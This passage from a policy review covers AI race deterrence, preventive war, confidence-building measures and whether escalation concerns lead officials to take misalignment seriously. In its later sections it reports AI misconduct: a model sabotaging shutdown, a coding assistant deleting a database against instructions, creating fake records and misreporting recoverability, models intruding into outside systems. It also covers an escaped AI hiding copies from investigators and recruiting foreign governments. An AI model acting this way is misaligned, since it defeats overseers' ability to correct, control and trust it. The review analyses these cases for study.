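Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. A saboteur also doesn't need to destroy everything, because the most advanced projects depend on a few enormous data centers, a fragile chip supply and companies with lax security. They name the intelligence recursion itself as the threshold, and add that vague thresholds can work. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat.

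The example is weaker than it looks because everyone can see a blackout, whereas a recursion happens inside a company's computers. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) similarly argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than the plan's proponents acknowledge. A recursion may also have no clear beginning. If AI does 30% of a laboratory's research one year and 60% the next, a rival would have to choose the percentage at which to attack and find a way to measure it.

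The RAND team also doubted that sabotage would deter anyone, since a country that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. Suppose, for example, that a government values winning the race at 100, its project costs 10, and sabotage succeeds with probability *s*. Racing is worthwhile as long as 100(1 − *s*) is more than 10, so sabotage must succeed more than 90% of the time to deter it. If a sabotaged country also suffered a punishment that set it back another 80, a success rate above 50% would be enough, but the threat would then be much more like an ordinary threat of war.

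Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful against a country that raced anyway, because the country would have to spend time and money on protection. They also say that sabotage works even if nobody can tell who did it. Anonymous sabotage can do damage, but it is less likely to convey a warning. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, which gives a saboteur cover, but developers who blame a software bug will start again. Tampering with a model's data or weights might even produce the kind of misaligned system the saboteur feared, if nobody notices in time.

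Mazarr bases his own proposal on a different forecast, that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programs, while improving their intelligence gathering, keeping up in AI and making their societies harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making the AI industry more resilient.

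Resilience, as Mazarr describes it, includes hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities, which Hendrycks and colleagues regard as provocative. If progress is gradual, Mazarr is probably right that protected facilities would calm both sides. If recursive self-improvement can run out of control within months, the same protection would make it harder for anyone outside the country to stop it. The disagreement about deterrence is therefore partly about how fast AI will improve.

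### How likely is a preventive war?

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a state would start a war over superintelligence. Leaders may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and visible signs that an AI was recursively improving itself might frighten a government as much. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, where the United States and China could easily end up fighting for other reasons. Rendall and colleagues also note that leaders who don't believe in superintelligence are less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it.

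RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* analyzes three scenarios and judges the probability of war low in absolute terms. It also finds that a country would be more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on human-level general AI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This is almost the reverse of MAIM, in which the country that is behind attacks.

In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon shares Horowitz's doubts that a disarming strike would work, even with far more advanced AI. The enemy could use decoys and keep systems off networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the actual strike. If they are right, a state that is behind in AI would have much less to fear, though Karl Mueller cautions that a mistaken fear could still lead it to attack.

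### The trap in racing

Some Americans accept these dangers and conclude that their country should race, so that it can spend part of its lead on safety. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to refute this view using its own assumptions. It assumes that superintelligence gives whoever builds it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They argue that three dangers follow:

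- **War.** A rational rival would see the project as a threat to its existence. If it can steal the research, the lead disappears, and if it cannot, it has a reason to attack.
- **Loss of control.** To overpower every army and every competing AI, the system would have to improve extremely fast. That leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling it, and makes losing control as harmful as possible.
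- **Concentrated power.** Whoever controls a system that can defeat foreign armies could also use it at home, for example in a coup.

The winner would have to survive all three. The paper argues that a decisive advantage and a high risk of losing control tend to come together, but it does not estimate how likely loss of control is. The link seems right for a sudden leap, but a country could also pull ahead gradually. The paper considers that less likely because rivals would have time to steal the technology or intervene.

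They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does but would rather race than be left behind. The table shows one country's payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 2 | 1 |

(These figures follow the paper's description. Its printed table has the 0 and the 2 the other way round, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did.)

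If the country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, it expects a payoff of 10*q* from holding back and 1 + *q* from racing. It should hold back if *q* is above one in nine, or about 11%. Inspections could therefore miss a great deal and still give the country enough confidence to hold back.

But this result holds only if being left behind is just slightly worse than a mutual race. If being left behind counts as −100 instead of 0, the country needs to be about 93% sure that its rival will show restraint. A government that fears for its survival might well see being left behind as that bad. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a mutual race also ends in war or a runaway AI, so its payoff should be close to −100 too. If it is −99, the required confidence falls back to 11%. The case for restraint thus depends on persuading governments that racing is nearly as dangerous as losing,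 and evidence about misalignment could change what states do by helping to persuade them.

In the paper's example, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that its superintelligence would escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It regards a Chinese success as no better than a Chinese loss of control, so it races. An inspection system that reduced the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision, and so would research showing that the 10% was really 30%.

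Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspection because a superintelligence project would need huge data centers that satellites can see. They draw on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best for technology that is not used throughout the economy and whose military version is easy to tell apart from the civilian one. In the Perry World House collection, however, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are often identical. Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general but make an exception for superintelligence. That exception is hard to defend because satellite images can't show whether a data center is being used to serve customers or to develop more advanced AI. Most leading AI companies are planning to automate AI research, as Hendrycks and Khoja note, so the same data centers could do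 both.

### Proving that control has returned

Restraint helps only if rivals believe in it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy their independence. They identify two difficulties. First, a country that would face serious consequences for breaking a promise today may face few once it has become far stronger. Second, a government that sincerely promises restraint may change its mind once it can dominate everyone else, or may be replaced by one that is not sincere.

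They think the task is easier if rivals are uncertain whether such dominance is possible, because a little reassurance might then prevent an attack. Uncertainty can also work against the country offering reassurance. They cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A rival might likewise assume that a private company's runaway agent was working for the US government.

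After an incident, a government would have to convince its rival both that it did not order what happened and that the system is back under control. If the system is an uncrewed vessel, a navy can prove control fairly well by bringing it into port, where satellites can photograph it. Control of software is harder to prove because software can be copied. Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that a model left a copy of itself somewhere, and their search would find such a copy 90% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that one exists is still about 9%. A second, independent search that also found nothing would reduce it to about 1%. But if the model knew how investigators search and hid from both methods, the second search would add very little. The rival would also have to trust the investigators, who work for the government it suspects.

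Rivalry between states may even help an escaped AI. Rendall and colleagues quote a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor that such an AI could send its code to foreign governments and promise to help them gain power. A government that received this offer might not report it. Some humans might therefore be willing to side with the AI, a possibility left out of the simplest versions of the misalignment argument, which treat humanity as a single side.

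### Agreements that rivals have tried

Rival states have long used confidence-building measures to lower the risk of a war that nobody wants. Horowitz and Scharre explain in their CNAS paper that these measures generally rely on transparency, notification and monitoring. The most relevant model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972.

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft regularly harassed each other. In May 1967, the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement required ships to keep well clear of each other and banned crews from practicing attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Each side had to warn mariners of dangerous exercises, usually three to five days ahead, and report collisions through naval attachés.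 Officers from the two navies also met every year to go over what had gone wrong.

The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement did not limit the number or type of ships, so neither navy had to give up anything it valued. In 1985, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. This is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that the agreement worked, because relations between the two countries had changed in other ways too.

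Horowitz and Scharre proposed an equivalent for autonomous systems, with agreed rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave when they meet. Software can follow such rules every time, while a tired or angry captain may not. They also suggested talks between military officers, sharing methods for testing AI, human control over nuclear launches, and a ban on uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons.

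The main multilateral text so far is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to test military AI thoroughly, train people to recognize automation bias, and be able to switch off a system that shows unintended behavior. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration is voluntary and has no inspections. An early draft included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version left it out.

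In the same year, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab published *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a report on a workshop about general-purpose models. The report discussed crisis hotlines, sharing information about incidents, published descriptions of models and their limits, labels showing where content came from, joint exercises to find weaknesses, and shared data and tests. Companies can carry out most of these measures themselves, which matters because they often learn of an incident before any government does.

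States and companies have adopted the measures unevenly:

| Measure | Adoption |
|---|---|
| Rules for encounters between crewed ships | Agreed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972 |
| The same for autonomous systems | A proposal |
| Testing and an off switch for military AI | Promised in the 2023 declaration, without China or Russia |
| Human control over nuclear use | Promised in separate statements, including one by the American and Chinese presidents |
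| No uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicles | Not adopted; Russia has developed the Poseidon drone |
| Published descriptions of AI models | Common among leading developers |

The least demanding measures have been adopted most widely. The CNAS paper adds a warning from the decades around 1900, when governments correctly foresaw dangers from aircraft and poison gas but often wrote rules that did not suit the weapons that appeared. Restraint also frequently collapsed once war began.

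### Which of these tools work on a misaligned system?

The practice of notifying a rival about dangerous incidents applies well to misaligned AI. A government that quickly reports a runaway agent gives its rival a reason not to attack, whether the cause was a wrong setting or a wrong goal. It can also share practical details, such as which accounts the agent is using, so that the rival can block it. A useful report would admit what the government doesn't yet know, because early explanations may need correcting. It would also have to arrive much sooner than OpenAI's report of the Medicare breach.

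Agreed rules of behavior transfer less well to AI. The 1972 agreement relied on officers who understood the rules and answered to superiors. An autonomous vessel with a faulty sensor could follow similar rules most of the time, and its failures would show up in the yearly review. A system that had learned to put its task first might follow the rules only when they did not interfere with the task, as the intrusions of 2026 suggest. Annual meetings would also be far too infrequent for models that developers replace every few months.

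Of the ideas used to study rival states, deterrence applies least well to AI. It requires someone to identify an adversary, tell it what not to do, and threaten something it values. An escaped AI might have no known location, and it might value nothing that a government could damage. The obvious threat is to switch it off, but Rendall and colleagues point out that an AI that expects this, and people who fear it will gain the upper hand, could each have a reason to move first, like Schelling's householder and burglar. Promising to leave the AI alone would not easily solve this, because the AI would have to trust people to keep the promise, and people would have to trust the AI to keep cooperating after it became stronger.

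Deterrence can still work on the people who decide whether to build such a system. They have budgets and countries they want to protect, and they can be located and threatened before training starts. Once the system has escaped, bombing the data center where it began may punish its developers without stopping copies running elsewhere.

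## Does the escalation framing help or weaken the case about misalignment?

Governments are unlikely to restrain or deter dangerous AI projects unless their officials believe the danger is real. Many of these officials first hear about AI risk as a matter of accidents and escalation, because it resembles problems they already handle. Two claims about what happens next compete:

- **Stepping stone:** Officials who accept that AI could cause accidents and escalation later take misalignment seriously.
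- **Stopping point:** They go no further, and adopt remedies that suit a malfunction but not a system with the wrong goal.

Suppose a defense official hears about the shot in the strait and funds better tests of radar software. If concern about accidents leads to concern about misalignment, this official should later be more likely than a similar colleague to fund work on misalignment, such as testing whether a model behaves differently when it seems that nobody is watching. If it doesn't, the official should be no more likely to fund that work, and the money should keep going to reliability tests, approval rules and hotlines.

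Comparing officials who attend a briefing on AI accidents with those who skip it could be misleading, because those who attend may already be more interested in AI. Suppose 40% of officials who are already interested in AI will eventually take up misalignment, and 5% of the rest will, regardless of what anyone tells them. If 80 of 100 attendees were already interested, 33 of the 100 will take up misalignment. If only 20 of 100 officials who skip the briefing were already interested, 12 will. The briefing would seem to have nearly tripled the number, although it had no effect.

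A better test would randomly assign officials to a briefing on accidents, on misalignment or on neither, then compare how the groups divide a budget. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, so the evidence comes from histories of organizations and studies of people who aren't officials.

### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

Officials might not need to change their minds. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed that people with different worries about AI form an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for agreeing on what to do while setting aside disagreement about why. Such an agreement suits cases where nobody can settle the disagreement soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples.

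Nuclear strategy has been cited as a precedent for cooperation between researchers who worry about AI's present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worry about far more capable future systems. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists joined to oppose defenses against ballistic missiles. They agreed closely on concrete policy goals, built links with officials and with Soviet scientists, and prepared the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such defenses. Researchers in nanotechnology, by contrast, quarreled in public in the early 2000s and arguably lost influence over policy.

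Something similar may be happening with AI. AI Frontiers reports that fear of AI in nuclear decisions has become one of the reasons for efforts in California and other states to limit the most advanced models. Such limits could also help against misalignment, even if legislators vote for them without considering it.

An agreement of this kind works less well when the reason for a measure affects its design. A general who fears malfunctions and a researcher who fears misalignment can both ask for an off switch. The general will test whether it works over a poor radio link, while the researcher will also want to know whether the AI system would interfere with it. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs in early trials by Palisade Research, an AI safety organization. Clearer instructions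 reduced the sabotage but did not end it for every model. A switch could pass the general's tests and still fail the researcher's. Stix and Maas themselves regard these agreements as a stopgap that may break down.

Some existential risk researchers have taken up the military version of the problem. In a chapter on military AI as a contributor to global catastrophe, Matthijs Maas, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci and Di Cooke doubted that swarms of autonomous weapons would soon threaten a catastrophe on that scale, because existing weapons of mass destruction can do the same harm more cheaply. They saw much more danger in the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* lists several routes, including brittle software that triggers a launch nobody wants, leaders who decide on poor information,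 and clashes between autonomous weapons.

This work shows that the same researchers can study both escalation and existential risk. It is weak evidence that concern about escalation will lead officials to take existential risk seriously, because these researchers took existential risk seriously before they turned to escalation.

### From nuclear command to warning signs

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, seems to fit the stepping-stone claim. It had studied AI in nuclear command before it published Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly's February 2026 report on how operators could lose control of an AI system.

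The report borrows a method called indications and warning, which American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to give early notice of an attack. Analysts first list the signs they would expect to see, called indicators, such as troop movements. An indication is evidence that one of them is actually happening. The report proposes seven indicators for AI:

- **Scheming:** pursuing a misaligned goal in secret while appearing aligned.
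- **Manipulation:** finding and exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight.
- **Deception:** systematically giving people false beliefs.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorized resource acquisition:** obtaining access, tools or human help beyond what the operator allowed.
- **Goal misgeneralization:** learning the wrong goal in training, as the navy's fuel planner did.
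- **Drift:** gradually losing alignment during use.

This list contains almost everything that *AI Accidents* left out in 2021. The method was designed for watching an enemy, whom analysts expect to have aims and to hide them. The escalation framing therefore kept more of the idea of misalignment than policy writers did when they described it as a kind of accident.

But a method for watching enemies can also make an event look more sinister than it was. The report describes an AI coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its operator that the data could not be restored. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues read this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. They may be right, but Anthropic had to revise its account of the 2026 intrusions partly because it had inferred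 too much from what its models wrote.

The case also shows a problem with the report's warning scale, which runs from level 0 (normal operation) to level 5 (control has fundamentally broken down). Level 4, "severe", has four conditions: widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. Deleting one database meets three of these, though IST calls the incident seemingly minor. IST would need to say how many conditions are enough for level 4. It takes no position on which level the world has reached.

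The report traces IST's interest in misalignment to a working group rather than to IST's earlier nuclear work. In April 2025, the group, which included leading AI companies and safety researchers, told IST that loss of control deserved attention. IST then held four closed meetings and two crisis exercises, which suggested that policymakers knew little about the subject. IST published its technical primer on AI in nuclear command later, in September 2025. Most of the evidence in the loss-of-control report comes from experiments on language models.

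New evidence and new contacts therefore seem to have mattered more than the nuclear work, though the background of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) did affect how it presented the risk. In IST's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026), Ritika Verma explains that policymakers already know the indications method and can use it to ask better questions. Steven Kelly, formerly of the FBI and the National Security Council, adds that loss of control differs from threats between states because it could undermine human agency whichever country builds the technology.

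Other cases are mixed. CNAS published Danzig's warning about accidents in 2018 and *Off Target*, on misalignment, in 2026. Horowitz has written about military AI accidents for years, yet in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* he and Kahn urged Washington to put practical uses ahead of superintelligence. An early concern about accidents was compatible with both results.

Legislators seem to have responded mainly to news about the models. In September 2025, two senators introduced a bill that could have the Department of Energy evaluate loss-of-control incidents. In 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, members of Congress proposed an emergency "kill switch" for AI and a halt to its development, as Biddle (2026) recounts in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*. These bills don't show that officials who had worried about escalation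 acted sooner.

### A danger that needs no superintelligence

*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, seems at first to argue only about escalation. It opens with a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Paul Slovic, a psychologist, and Herbert Lin respond that today's systems could cause a nuclear war while people remain nominally in charge. They argue that AI need only affect the information that reaches leaders, whose minds already handle such decisions badly.

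They describe a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no more American troops killed:

1. One group learned that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and 31.6% supported it.
2. Another group learned that it would kill 2 million, and 27.6% supported it.
3. Participants later saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%.

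The small difference between the two groups is an example of psychic numbing, in which people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims. The last result is more troubling, because the worse strike made the smaller one look moderate. As far as participants knew, all the casualty figures were accurate, so better information would not have removed either effect. However, the experiment did not involve AI, and it surveyed ordinary people rather than a president with advisers. It is good evidence of a human weakness but does not show how much AI would worsen it.

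The article sets misalignment aside without arguing against it. Escalation can happen without a misaligned AI, but that isn't evidence that misalignment is rare. The experiment even helps the case about misalignment, because it suggests that a misaligned adviser could win support for a limited strike just by listing a much worse one beside it.

Slovic and Lin call for institutional guardrails that protect leaders from their worst impulses. If one of these guardrails required several people to approve a nuclear strike, a misaligned AI adviser would have to mislead all of them, so the rule would also offer some protection against misalignment. It would not help anyone find out what goal the AI had learned, nor would it stop an AI agent that broke into a rival's networks.

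Other writers do treat the two dangers as competitors, but they make the opposite complaint, that fear of rogue AI hides the danger of ordinary mistakes. Their main example comes from *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story based on unnamed sources. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the American military planned to intercept the ship. Biddle says that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce the report.

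If the account is right, the incident was a near miss of the kind the escalation literature predicted, and people were in charge throughout. Biddle argues that hardly anyone cared because the technology industry was busy with imaginary doomsdays. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) summarizes a similar argument by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, and notes that nobody had independently verified the incident.

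The incident is a good reason to check AI-written intelligence, but poor evidence that one fear displaced the other. Biddle's article appeared ten days after CNN's, which was early to judge the response. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that supporters of the broader claim, that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, must show that attention has shifted, that the talk caused the shift, and that the shift harms work on other problems. For example, the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in AI investment that people sometimes blame on this talk, and it also explains the talk itself.

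The stopping-point claim has to pass the same three tests. The podcaster Liron Shapira complains that the Bulletin does not treat rogue AI as the most urgent danger when it sets the Doomsday Clock, and he cites a 2024 remark by the Bulletin's chief executive at the time that "we're not yet convinced that it's existential". This shows that an organization can worry about nuclear war for decades and still doubt the misalignment argument, but not that the worry caused the doubt. The Bulletin may have found the evidence available in 2024 too weak.

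### Whether one fear crowds out another

The best experiments on crowding out are by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online studies between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

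The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed participants' average ratings, compared with the control group:

| What participants rated | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12, not significant |
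| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

"Not significant" here means not significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. The researchers had registered 69 in advance, and if none were true, about three would still pass the usual 5% test by luck. Only the drop of 0.42 points suggests that fear of extinction makes present harms seem less serious, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not appear in the larger third study. Participants also remained more worried about immediate harms than existential ones, both about AI's capability to cause them and about their likelihood.

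These experiments are fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make the public care less about present harms, but they are only indirect evidence about security officials. They tested whether existential risk draws attention away from immediate harms such as bias and job losses, while the stopping-point claim is that escalation draws attention away from misalignment. A nuclear war started by a software error fits neither the existential nor the immediate category well, because the technology exists now but the harm would be catastrophic.

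A survey participant can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but an official with $10 million who spends $8 million on radar testing has only $2 million left for misalignment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. The participants read five headlines and then answered questions, whereas officials work for years in organizations that reward some kinds of expertise more than others.

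### Judging each risk on its own

In both claims, the escalation argument matters because of its effect on the misalignment argument. A third view is that the risks are separate, and that each deserves attention whether or not it strengthens the case for the other. Hoes and Gilardi's participants seemed to treat existential and immediate risks as distinct, since their answers about the two formed separate clusters. That finding describes opinion, but there are also practical reasons to keep escalation and misalignment separate.

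Suppose the military required a second analyst to check the sources of every AI-written report before commanders acted on it. The rule might have stopped the plans to intercept the Chinese ship, but it would do little about misalignment, so a safety researcher who promotes the escalation argument only as an introduction to misalignment would see almost no value in it. That researcher also has a reason to exaggerate the escalation argument, and officials who notice will be less likely to trust the researcher's next warning.

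Judging each risk on its own also avoids a mistake that *Big bang, low bar* finds in a Nature editorial, which urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This applies to both a mistaken nuclear war and a permanent loss of human control over AI, and the existence of one danger does not make the other safer to ignore.

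The risks of escalation and misalignment are still connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI can make other existential risks worse, and a runaway agent could set off a crisis between states. Many measures also help with both risks. Suppose keeping detailed records of what military AI agents do costs 10 and prevents harm worth 6 from escalation and 7 from misalignment. An official who cared about only one of the risks would reject the measure, but one who assessed each risk separately and then added the benefits would pay for it, because the total benefit of 13 is more than the cost.
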